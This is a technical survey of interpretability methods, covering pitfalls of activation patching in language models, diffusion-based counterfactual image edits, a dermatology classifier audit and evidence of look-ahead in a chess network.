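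Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They tested the third unit of the toy network, which obviously carries the signal, by removing the disconnected part. The output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect. The test would therefore reject the correct answer, because a change in the third unit alone can be split into a part that affects the output and a part that the second unit could cancel, and the test counts the latter as disconnected.

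They also point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the preference by almost half is a lot for one component, since several components usually contribute to it.

Wu and colleagues are right that a large disconnected part doesn't prove that a direction is misleading. The stronger evidence is that copying the whole MLP activation didn't help and that random weights worked as well. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer may instead contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They doubt this is common, partly because they expect similar directions in almost any MLP layer between two components that share a feature.

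### Testing detectors on planted pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which successful patches are misleading. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In each test they planted 24 units that activate only if an internal signal exceeds its maximum across the test sentences. The units are therefore inactive on these sentences and don't change the model's answers. After a patch, switching the units off shows whether the new answer depended on them.

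They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she". They tested whether detectors could pick out misleading successes, which are patches that gave the intended answer only while the planted units were on. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random misleading success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the averages for different models, tasks and types of pathway.

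| Detector | Pathway pushes units out of their normal range | Every unit stays in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| restricting later units to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| also moving later activations close to natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations at the patched place, the obvious measure for detecting misleading successes, was often worse than guessing because misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the network's real mechanism often needs a larger change.

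Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the patched network with later units restricted to the values they take on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual units out of range, but Liu and Chen designed those pathways to be detectable this way and treat them as a sanity check. Pathways that use unusual combinations of ordinary values are the harder test, and the results on them ranged from excellent to worse than guessing.

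Searching for a direction made the problem worse. On the "he" or "she" task, pathways that pushed units out of range supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of the cases where learned directions succeeded. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced this share of successes from nearly all to under 5%, while the patches' success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

The results are more reassuring for models without planted pathways, where at most 0.8% of successful standard patches relied heavily on out-of-range activity. For patches that copied a whole activation, the figure was 0.0% in every model and task. But when Liu and Chen applied the same check to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of misleading successes if units left their normal range and at most 2.6% if they didn't. So the low figures can't rule out unusual combinations of in-range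 activity. Liu and Chen also tested only language models, using pairs of short sentences that differed in one word. Image pairs can change far more of the network at once.

### Closer pairs

A smaller difference between the two inputs usually makes the mixture less strange. In the brightness example, copying b from a scene with brightness 1.5 into the night scene gives a difference of 0.5, which is too small to trigger braking.

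Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive a limit for one part of the problem. Restoring a component and destroying it can have different effects, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, and the gap between the two effects is the *interaction*. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's activations in the two runs, and δ_B the difference in everything that bypasses it. Then, for a smooth decision measure,

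|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C,

where C is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the states involved. Halving both differences reduces the limit to a quarter, if C stays the same. The second factor is a reason to prefer local edits. Turning a traffic light red should leave most of the planner's other activations nearly unchanged, whereas turning day into night may change all of them.

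In GPT-2 Small, the two directions of patching ranked the attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) when the sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was about 0.51 when the sentences differed more, and it was as low as 0.10 in some larger models.

But a closer pair doesn't remove the problem. If the planner braked when b − a exceeded 0.1, even the small change in brightness would make it brake. In the toy network, the misleading direction works for any two inputs, including 1 and 1.01, because the network is linear.

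Very close pairs can also hide components that matter. When GPT-2 chooses between two names, it uses *induction heads* to help detect that one name appears twice. If the edited sentence uses three different names, no name is repeated, and one of these heads ranks second out of 144. If the edit only swaps the two names, both sentences still contain a repeated name, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26.

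### Controls

*Patching both ways* reveals interactions. In the brightness example, copying b from noon into night makes the planner brake, but the reverse copy does nothing. In a more realistic case, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring one of GPT-2's attention heads raised the logit difference by 2.575, while destroying the head lowered it by only 0.294. Such a gap is a warning that the patch may have used an abnormal route, but not proof, since ordinary backup components can cause one too.

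Agreement between the two directions doesn't prove that a patch is good either. In the four-activation example, copying h₂ in the reverse direction changes the score from −1 to 1, so the misleading patch appears to work perfectly in both directions. The toy network also passes this check. Copying a larger unit exposes the cancellation, because copying h₁ and h₂ together has no effect, just as copying the whole MLP activation failed in GPT-2.

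*Patching unrelated places* shows how easily the decision changes when the copied activation shouldn't carry the feature. In the counting study, one could copy the activation at a background cell that is empty in both images. If that also changed the count, the effect wouldn't be specific to the shapes' tokens.

Liu and Chen ran a control of this kind by keeping their search for a direction away from the strongest known signals. In GPT-2 with planted pathways that pushed units out of range, the search still changed "he" to "she" or the reverse in 12% to 26% of cases, and every success depended mainly on the planted units. In Pythia-6.9B without planted pathways, the search succeeded in 24% to 33% of cases under a milder restriction, but none of the 2,232 successes relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The real signal in Pythia probably extended beyond the excluded directions. A control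 must therefore use a place where the feature is unlikely to be present, which is hard to guarantee in later layers, where tokens have exchanged information.

Testing a patch on *held-out pairs* shows whether it works only on the examples used to choose it. Wu and colleagues criticize an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction could simply force one answer. For images, held-out pairs should vary the background and the object's position, so that a patch can't succeed by copying details specific to one scene. They should also cover different situations, since a patch may have side effects in only some of them.

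Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the effect persisted. A dormant pathway can generalize as well as a real one, so testing on held-out pairs can't replace the comparison with the whole component.

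## Generating minimal edits of natural images

Patching in both directions and testing on held-out pairs usually require far more edited photographs than a research team could retouch by hand. Most recent methods for automating these edits use a *diffusion model*, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images.

### Adding noise and removing it

During training, the model receives a photograph x mixed with random noise ε:

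z_t = √ᾱ_t × x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε.

As the step number t increases, the factor ᾱ_t falls from close to 1, where the photograph is almost intact, towards 0, where only noise remains. The model learns to estimate the noise ε from z_t. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it estimates, adding a smaller amount of fresh noise each time.

Editing an existing photograph starts partway along. The program adds noise up to a middle step, which wipes out fine detail but keeps the layout, and then denoises. Without any steering, the result is a slightly different version of the same photograph. To steer it towards another class, each denoising step becomes

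z_(t−1) = μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t) × g_t + fresh noise,

where μ(z_t) is the slightly cleaner image the diffusion model proposes, Σ(z_t) is the variance of the fresh noise, and g_t is the gradient of a loss with three terms:

L = λ_c × L_class + λ_p × L_perc + λ_l × ‖x_t − x‖₁.

Here x_t is a clean version of the current image. L_class falls as the classifier gives the target class a higher probability, so the gradient moves the image towards that class. L_perc compares the structure and appearance of x_t with the original, and the last term sums the absolute pixel differences. These two terms keep the image near the original. The λs set the balance between the terms, and the diffusion model keeps the result close to the data manifold.

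### From DiME to FiRe

The classifier was trained on clean photographs, so its gradient is unreliable on a half-noisy image. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in 2022, therefore fully denoises a copy of the current image at every step, computes the gradient on that clean copy, and divides it by √ᾱ_t to apply it to the noisy image. Starting at step 60, this takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps, consistent with the figure of about 1,800 in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026).

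A later version, FastDiME, estimates the clean image in one step by rearranging the noising formula:

x_t ≈ (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) × estimated noise) / √ᾱ_t.

Suppose ᾱ_t is 0.64, a pixel's true value is 0.5 and its noise is −0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the model estimates the noise as −0.4, its estimate of the clean value is (0.1 + 0.24)/0.8 = 0.425 instead of 0.5. Errors like this can make the classifier's gradient unstable.

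DiME also redraws the whole picture, so the background may change along with the smile. ACE, the method in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, approaches the edit from the other side. It runs an adversarial attack on the clean image, but puts a diffusion model between that image and the classifier:

1. Add a little noise to the current image (5 steps out of 50 for small face photographs) and denoise it.
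2. Run the classifier on the result and trace its gradient back through the denoising to the image's pixels.
3. Change the pixels to favour the target class, with a penalty for moving away from the original. Do this 50 times.
4. Mark the region where the edited image differs most from the original, and restore the original pixels everywhere else.

Noising and denoising remove most of the faint, fine-grained patterns that ordinary attacks rely on, so the search has to find changes that survive the filter. The last step is needed because the filter also makes its own changes. In the paper's example, a search aimed at the smile can also alter the hairstyle. A technique called RePaint restores the original details by denoising the marked region once more while pasting in the surrounding original at each noise level, which blends the edges.

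Tracing gradients through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and ACE chooses the region only after the search has ended. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, went back to DiME's approach and instead choose the region afresh at each step. MaskDiME ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the classifier's loss for the target class, and allows changes only in the top 5% for smiles or 10% for most other edits. If M is 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere,

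z_(t−1) = M × (steered step) + (1 − M) × (original with noise added to step t − 1).

A second, smaller mask limits where the clean image given to the classifier can change. Without it, that image soon resembles the target class, the classifier's gradient shrinks, and the distance terms outweigh it. MaskDiME avoids DiME's inner loop by using FastDiME's one-step estimate, and it needs about a tenth of ACE's memory.

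The noise level still changes throughout the edit. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness, because edits spread into irrelevant areas when there is a lot of noise and the image can hardly change when there is little. FiRe stays at one middle level, a mixture of 60% photograph and 40% noise, which it updates up to 15 times. After each update, a different kind of generative model turns the mixture into a clean image in a single step. A region that has been opened for editing stays open in the noisy mixture, so later updates can't undo a half-finished change. FiRe stops when the classifier gives the target class a probability of 85%, which more than 99% of its successful edits reach within ten updates.

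These masks suit features that occupy one small area. At each update FiRe keeps only the largest connected patch of influential pixels, slightly enlarged, and the final image matches the original outside that patch. FiRe therefore can't edit two separate places together, for example by turning a traffic light green and removing the car ahead. A narrow mask also can't reveal that a classifier depends on the colour balance of the whole photograph.

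### Measuring the edits

Papers on image editing report many of the same measures:

- *Flip rate* is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the target class.
- *FID* (Fréchet inception distance) measures realism. A separate network describes each image with a list of features, and FID compares their averages and spreads in two sets of images. For a single feature it would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Lower is better.
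- *sFID* compares edited images with originals from a different half of the data.
- *Face similarity* measures closeness. It is the cosine similarity between a face-recognition network's descriptions of the original and the edited face, with 1 meaning no difference.
- *MNAC* is the mean number of facial attributes that change, according to a separate network.
- *COUT* measures how strongly the edit shifts the classifier's output from the original class towards the target. Higher is better.

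The split in sFID corrects a bias in FID that the ACE paper points out. An edited photograph keeps most of its original pixels, so a set of edits gets a good FID partly because little has changed. Returning every photograph unedited would give a perfect FID of 0.

The table gives results for adding or removing a smile in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at 128 × 128 pixels. The ACE figures are for the version that penalizes the sum of absolute pixel changes.

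| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Face similarity | MNAC | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.73 | 3.72 | 0.53 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 6.13 | 0.76 | 3.12 | 0.45 |
| ACE | 97.6% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.87 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 3.29 | 0.91 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 3.14 | 0.93 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

FiRe's FID is less than a quarter of DiME's (lower means more realistic images), but the gap is smaller on sFID, where FiRe scores 3.14 and DiME 4.89. The masks account for much of the improvement. When Guo and colleagues removed them from MaskDiME, the flip rate stayed at 100% but FID rose from 0.71 to 15.94. With a mask that stayed fixed during the edit, FID was 4.21.

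FiRe's low COUT is a drawback for activation patching, which needs a large gap between the two inputs' scores. The low COUT is partly due to FiRe stopping soon after the decision changes. When Zeng and colleagues turned off early stopping on larger face photographs, COUT rose from 0.62 to 0.66, but FID worsened from 1.98 to 3.47. MaskDiME's stronger edits may make better pairs, even though they change about one more attribute on average.

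FiRe makes 1,000 smile edits in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. Guo and colleagues timed MaskDiME at more than 30 times the speed of DiME and 2.5 times that of FastDiME. But FiRe needs a new generative model for each dataset, while MaskDiME can reuse an existing diffusion model. Training FiRe's model for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four GPUs. FiRe saves roughly 13 minutes per 1,000 edits, so the time saved would equal the training time only after nearly 100,000 edits.

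Faces are also easy to edit because they all have much the same layout. When the methods had to turn sorrel horses into zebras or the reverse, DiME never changed the classifier's decision, FastDiME changed it in 14% of cases, and ACE in 47% or 81%, depending on the distance measure it used. MaskDiME reached 99.7%. RCSB, the method from *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, changed slightly fewer decisions (94.7%) but produced much more realistic animals, with an FID of 8.0 compared with MaskDiME's 32.5. On street scenes, where the classifier chooses between "forward" and "slow down", MaskDiME flipped every decision, sometimes by changing the colour of a traffic light.

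*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) replaces step-by-step steering with a single network that converts images directly from any class to any other. The network is trained on pairs of similar images from the two classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, all of its edits reached the target class, compared with 16% for FastDiME. But the classification usually changes early along the path from the original to the final image, and the rest of the path only makes the new object look convincing. The original and final images therefore make a poor contrast pair, because much of the difference between them is unnecessary for the decision. An image taken just after the classification changes would differ less from the original, though it might look unfinished.

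### The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer

An edit can score well on every measure in the table without revealing what the classifier normally uses, because realistic images can still exploit quirks like the dip at a head angle of 11 degrees. Bender and colleagues designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to avoid such quirks. It works as follows:

1. Train a smoothed copy of the classifier.
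2. Add noise to the photograph, denoise it, and trace the copy's gradient back through the denoising to find a change that favours the target class.
3. Take a small step in that direction.
4. Remove any part of the change that repeats an earlier edit of the same photograph.
5. Restore the original pixels outside the region that needs to change.
6. Run the *original* classifier. If its decision hasn't flipped, go back to step 2.
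7. Start again from the untouched photograph to look for a different edit.

Averaging the classifier's gradient over many nearby images at each step could smooth it in principle, but would take too much computation. Bender and colleagues instead train a smoother copy of the classifier to match the original's outputs on altered images, including blends of two photographs and adversarial examples. They also build the copy with smoother functions. The copy only guides the search, and an edit counts as a success only if it changes the original classifier's decision.

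ACE restores the original pixels once, after the search, which can remove part of the change that flipped the decision. SCE restores them at every step, so the search can compensate for what the restoration removes.

The blocking in step 4 produced two different edits for the blond-hair classifier. It applies to both the pixels and the diffusion model's internal description of the image. Most photographs allow only one or two distinct edits. Finally, SCE groups similar edits from the whole dataset and ranks the groups, so researchers can examine the strongest kinds of change first.

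Bender and colleagues tested whether the edits reveal the right feature by using classifiers with known faults, including the two misled by a copyright tag and by the background behind a square. A third classified tissue samples as benign or malignant, but its malignant training samples all came from one hospital and its benign ones all came from another.

| Misleading feature | Method | Flip rate | Flips that also work on a second copy | Errors removed by retraining |
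|---|---|---|---|---|
| copyright tag | ACE | 34% | 56% | 38% |
| copyright tag | FastDiME | 58% | 15% | 8% |
| copyright tag | SCE | 94% | 100% | 70% |
| background | ACE | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| background | FastDiME | 24% | 37% | −3% |
| background | SCE | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| hospital | ACE | 57% | 29% | 7% |
| hospital | FastDiME | 78% | 60% | 16% |
| hospital | SCE | 53% | 100% | 22% |

The fourth column tests the edits on a copy of the classifier trained from a different random start. An edit that exploits a quirk of one network's parameters should fail on that copy. The test somewhat favours SCE, because SCE finds its edits using a similar copy.

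A method is less likely to score well in the last column by accident. A simulated user, who knows which feature ought to matter, looks at the edits and corrects the training data, and the classifier is then retrained. If the edits hide the fault, the user can't correct it. SCE scores best on all three datasets, but its margin on the tissue samples is small, and almost half of its searches there failed.

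On the squares, SCE changed the background about as often as the background dominated the classifier's decision (a ratio of 104%). The ratio was 37% for ACE and 0% for DiME. Without smoothing, the flip rate on this test fell from 100% to 2%. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to plateaus, where the classifier's output barely changes and the gradient gives no direction to follow. On ordinary smiles, where plateaus are less of a problem, SCE flipped 81% of decisions and ACE flipped 99%.

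### When two attributes change together

A generative model learns which attributes occur together in its training images. If most smiling people in those images wear make-up, an edit that adds a smile may also add make-up, so that the original and edited images no longer differ only in the smile. The pair then has the same weakness as the tank photographs, because a classifier that uses only the smile and one that also uses make-up may respond to it in the same way.

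A mask helps separate attributes that occupy different parts of the image, such as the smile and hairstyle in ACE's example, but it can't separate attributes that share pixels, such as skin tone and lighting. A lock can sometimes help. With the blond-hair classifier, it limited the change in hair colour during the second search, so the resulting edit is better evidence that gender matters than a single edit that changed both gender and hair colour.

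One common measure, *counterfactual difference*, checks how closely the attributes that change in an edit match the correlations in the training data, with lower scores for a closer match. It therefore favors edits that change correlated attributes together. On CelebA smiles, ACE scores 1.73 and FiRe 2.59, so ACE looks better even though FiRe changes far fewer attributes. The measure may be reasonable for judging whether an edited face is plausible, but a contrast pair should break these correlations.

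Oueslati and colleagues bring the attributes into the open with a method called C-VCE. The denoising network has a narrow middle section, and they insert a list of named concepts there, such as "smiling" and "young". The network normally fills in the list from the noisy image. To make an edit, the user overwrites one entry, for example by setting "smiling" to 1, and the rest of the network estimates the noise as if the face were smiling. The method then exaggerates the effect of the new value:

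steered noise = (1 + w) × (estimate with the new concepts) − w × (ordinary estimate).

At the paper's preferred setting of w = 3, estimates of 0.5 and 0.4 for some pixel give 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8. This applies only inside a mask based on a classifier's gradient. Elsewhere, the method uses

(z_t − √ᾱ_t × x) / √(1 − ᾱ_t),

which is exactly the noise that would turn the original x into the current image, so removing it leads back to the original.

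Oueslati and colleagues compared how well C-VCE and L-DVCE add smiles to faces. L-DVCE steers a diffusion model with a separate classifier. C-VCE's average pixel change was 31% smaller (0.0156 against 0.0227), and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its images, compared with 3.8% for L-DVCE. L-DVCE also sometimes produced glowing teeth, but its flip rate was slightly higher, at 99.8% against 97.9%.

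The list lets a researcher specify an edit precisely, including which attributes should stay the same, but the network may not make the requested edit. When Oueslati and colleagues requested a beard on female faces, a rare combination in CelebA, C-VCE mostly left the faces unchanged and changed the classifier's decision in only 1.3% of cases. L-DVCE succeeded in 74.8%, but the beards looked pasted on. Oueslati and colleagues present C-VCE's behaviour as a strength because it respects the correlations in the data. However, a researcher testing whether a classifier treats beards and gender separately needs the same female face with and without a beard, and C-VCE rarely produces that pair. L-DVCE does produce it, but the classifier might be responding to the artifacts.

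In another of the paper's examples, C-VCE changed a face from female to male and removed the make-up but kept the long hair, because CelebA includes plenty of men with long hair. This fits Monteiro and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, in which a few exceptions to the usual pairing of digit and colour, sampled more often in training, taught an editor to change the digit without the colour. A possible remedy is therefore to add more exceptions to the editor's training images, which leaves the classifier under study unchanged. Where exceptions are unavailable, researchers can use a separate network to measure the other attributes before and after each edit, and discard pairs in which those attributes changed. The same check is useful for editors that follow written instructions, which researchers use for road scenes.

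### Dermatologists name the features

C-VCE can edit only the concepts on its list, so it suits testing a specific suspicion. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues generated edits without a preset list of concepts, then had dermatologists describe what had changed. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

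They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two, Scanoma and SSCD, came from smartphone apps. DeepDerm and ModelDerm were academic systems, and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition. They used 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

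The audit used Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, an older technique than diffusion. In this technique, a generative model trains alongside a classifier and learns which realistic changes to an image alter the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues trained ten such models, one for each combination of classifier and image type, and modified the technique to discourage changes that have no effect on the classifier.

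For every lesion, the generative model made two edits, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these with each other is safer than comparing either with the original. If the model slightly blurs everything it produces, both edits are equally blurred, so the blur doesn't show up as a difference.

The team discarded edits that ended on the wrong side of the classifier's threshold or contained visible artifacts. Two dermatologists then independently studied the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier or edit each pair came from. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences in their own words. Together they assessed thousands of images.

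| Feature | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| darker lesion | more malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| more colours in the lesion | usually more malignant |
| irregular pigment network | more malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images |
| brown spots on the surrounding skin | depends on the classifier |
| pinker surrounding skin | depends on the classifier |
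| more pronounced skin grooves | more benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| hair | usually more benign on dermoscopic images |
| darker surrounding skin | more malignant on clinical photographs |

Dermatologists also use the first three features. DeGrave and colleagues found no literature establishing the others as common diagnostic signs, though some could be indirectly informative. Brown spots, for example, may reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. ModelDerm had never been trained on dermoscopic images. On these images, it disagreed with the dermatologists about which edit looked malignant more often than expected by chance.

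The team could check the effect of the pink tint independently because a program can shift a photograph's colour without changing anything else. They did this to all 20,260 dermoscopic images. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, consistent with the generated pairs. The tint probably comes from lighting or camera settings, so the same app could give a patient different results in different rooms. No comparable tool existed for most of the other features. For instance, nobody could reliably add an irregular pigment network to a lesion without changing anything else.

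How often the dermatologists noticed a feature is only a rough guide to how much it affects a classifier. They reported a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but when the team shifted the colour directly, DeepDerm responded most, with its score dropping by 0.17. How often a feature is reported also depends on how common it is in the images, how readily the generative model changes it, and how easily a person can see it. Dermatologists might not report a pattern that affects a classifier but has no name in dermatology.

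The darker surrounding skin could represent a darker skin tone or dimmer lighting. The generative models may not have separated the two, and the pairs can't show which one the classifiers respond to. The effect was strongest in SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. DeGrave and colleagues consider both possibilities worrying because many cameras reproduce light skin more accurately than dark skin. Even a classifier that responds only to lighting could therefore give worse results for people with darker skin.

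Later medical studies use diffusion models. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* applies them to classifiers of cancer tissue. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell the edited images from real ones. Greater realism doesn't answer the question about skin tone, because darker skin and dimmer light can both look realistic. Answering it would require photographs of the same skin under different lights, or an editor trained on them.

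The dermatology audit identified input features that affect the classifiers but did not examine their internals. The colour-shifted photographs would make the best activation-patching pairs for finding where DeepDerm processes the pink tint, because they line up pixel for pixel and differ only in colour. For features that no simple program can change, the next best pairs would be the benign and malignant edits of the same lesion, although these often differ in several features.

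## Board games: legal one-piece edits chosen with a weaker network

Chess positions can be edited without a generative model. A short program can list every way to add, remove or move a piece, and a rule checker can throw out the illegal results. Choosing among the remaining edits is harder because most of them either leave the best move unchanged or ruin it for a trivial reason. Jenner and colleagues automated that choice using a second, much weaker chess network.

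Jenner and colleagues studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines it with a search through possible continuations. They left out the search and used only the network's move probabilities. A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs. They wanted to know whether the network works out future moves internally, which they call *look-ahead*, or only picks moves that resemble good ones.

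In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, g6 is the target square of the first move and h4 is the target square of the third. Without the rook move, White has just lost a knight, so a player who finds the knight move has probably looked ahead.

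### Choosing the edit

The procedure for each puzzle has five steps:

1. Generate candidates by adding one pawn of either colour to an empty square, removing one pawn, or moving one other piece to any empty square. Discard illegal positions, such as those in which the player who has just moved is in check. A few hundred candidates usually remain.
2. Keep only the candidates in which Leela gives the original best move a probability below 10%.
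3. Drop those that lower the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2.
4. Drop those that improve the position by more than 0.1 for the player to move, measured as Leela's probability of winning minus its probability of losing.
5. From the rest, pick the one that least changes the weak network's probabilities over all moves.

The three kinds of change in step 1 keep the search small, and they almost always include a suitable edit. The resulting positions are legal but not necessarily reachable.

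Step 2 ensures that the edit changes Leela's decision enough for patching. Leela gives the right move a probability of at least 50% in every puzzle the team used, so a drop below 10% lowers the move's log odds by at least 2.2.

Step 3 removes edits that spoil the move for an obvious reason. If someone moved White's knight to a distant corner, it could no longer reach g6, and patching would mostly find the places in the network that register where the knight stands. Jenner and colleagues give the example of an enemy pawn that directly attacks the move's target square. Even a weak network responds to changes like these. The weak network gives the right move at most 10% before the edit, and a drop of 0.2 in log odds would take 10% to 8.3%, so the filter allows very little change.

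An edit can also make the best move less likely by making another move better. If it puts Black's queen where White can take it for nothing, Leela might favour the capture even though nothing is wrong with the knight move. Step 4 removes such cases, because winning a queen greatly improves White's position.

For step 5, the team compares the weak network's move probabilities before the edit, p, with those after it, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

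½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical. With only two moves, a shift from 50:50 to 60:40 gives about 0.005, and a shift from 50:50 to 90:10 gives about 0.10. This measures the size of an edit by its effect on a weak player rather than by the number of pieces changed.

In the knight puzzle, the procedure chose a change at h6. That square is on the same file as h4, so a piece there could block the rook's attack up the board. The knight move looks about as natural as before, but it may no longer lead to mate.

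The weak network has 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million, so it will miss anything complicated, whether that is look-ahead or an elaborate memorized pattern such as "sacrifice the knight on g6 if the pawn's capture opens a file that a rook can reach". The filter makes a pair more likely to test look-ahead, but it can't distinguish look-ahead from pattern matching. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and acknowledges that the results don't settle whether Leela truly plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

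Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand after looking at some positions, and describe the exact values as somewhat arbitrary. They didn't tune the thresholds on the patching results, which matters because trying many filters could produce edits that favour the hypothesis.

### From h6 to h4 to g6

The team copied activations from the edited run into the base run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell. In the knight puzzle, the largest effect was at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in a middle layer and at g6 in a late one.

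H6 and g6 were bound to matter. The inputs differ only at h6, so every later difference starts there. Leela computes a move's score only from the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands, which makes g6 important in the last layers. Neither reason applies to h4, where the inputs are the same and White can't usefully play yet.

The same pattern held on average across the puzzles. The average drop of 1.88 in log odds mentioned earlier came from patching the third move's target square in layer 10. The largest effect from any of the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The gap is more convincing because taking the maximum favours the comparison squares.

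Patching the squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that patching can't reveal its role because a network that loses information about Black's best defence won't rate White's first move any lower. Cruz trained probes to predict the target squares of future moves and found that they could often recover those of the opponent's moves too. So the network encodes the replies, even though destroying that information barely affects its choice of move.

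Patching the attention heads one at a time singled out L12H12, head 12 in layer 12. An attention head moves information between squares, and it computes a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares that sets how much passes from one to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was for information moving from the third move's target square to the first move's, which is from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle.

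Jenner and colleagues then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. Unlike a contrast pair, a deletion could disrupt the network in ways that no real position would, but the comparison with the other weights makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. Deleting the single weight had only a small effect in most puzzles, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

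Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Of the 360 heads, the team found 78 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except to the square the rook came from. They did the same for knight and bishop moves, and for all three pieces they used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads of other piece types, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

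A probe using only activations from unedited positions predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela. A probe can't show that the network uses the information, but its success means that strange edited positions didn't create the signal at h4. Jenner and colleagues also repeated the patching with the network's estimate of its winning chances as the decision measure and got similar results.

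### What the filters select

The weak network also helped choose the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those in which the weak network gave each of the player's moves at most 10%, Leela gave each at least 50%, and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. The last condition ensures that there is a single line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles passed. (Cruz and a later replication give the weak network's two thresholds as 5% and 70%, so anyone repeating the work should check the code.)

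The surviving puzzles are an unusual sample because the first two moves have the same target square in 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This usually happens because the first move is a sacrifice, like the knight on g6, which the opponent captures where it lands. A weak network tends to miss sacrifices because they lose material immediately, so keeping only the puzzles it fails favors sacrifices.

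This also affects the results. Most of the effects were weaker when the first two moves had different target squares. For L12H12, the comparison reversed, and zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095. An average over all the filtered puzzles therefore mostly reflects sacrifices.

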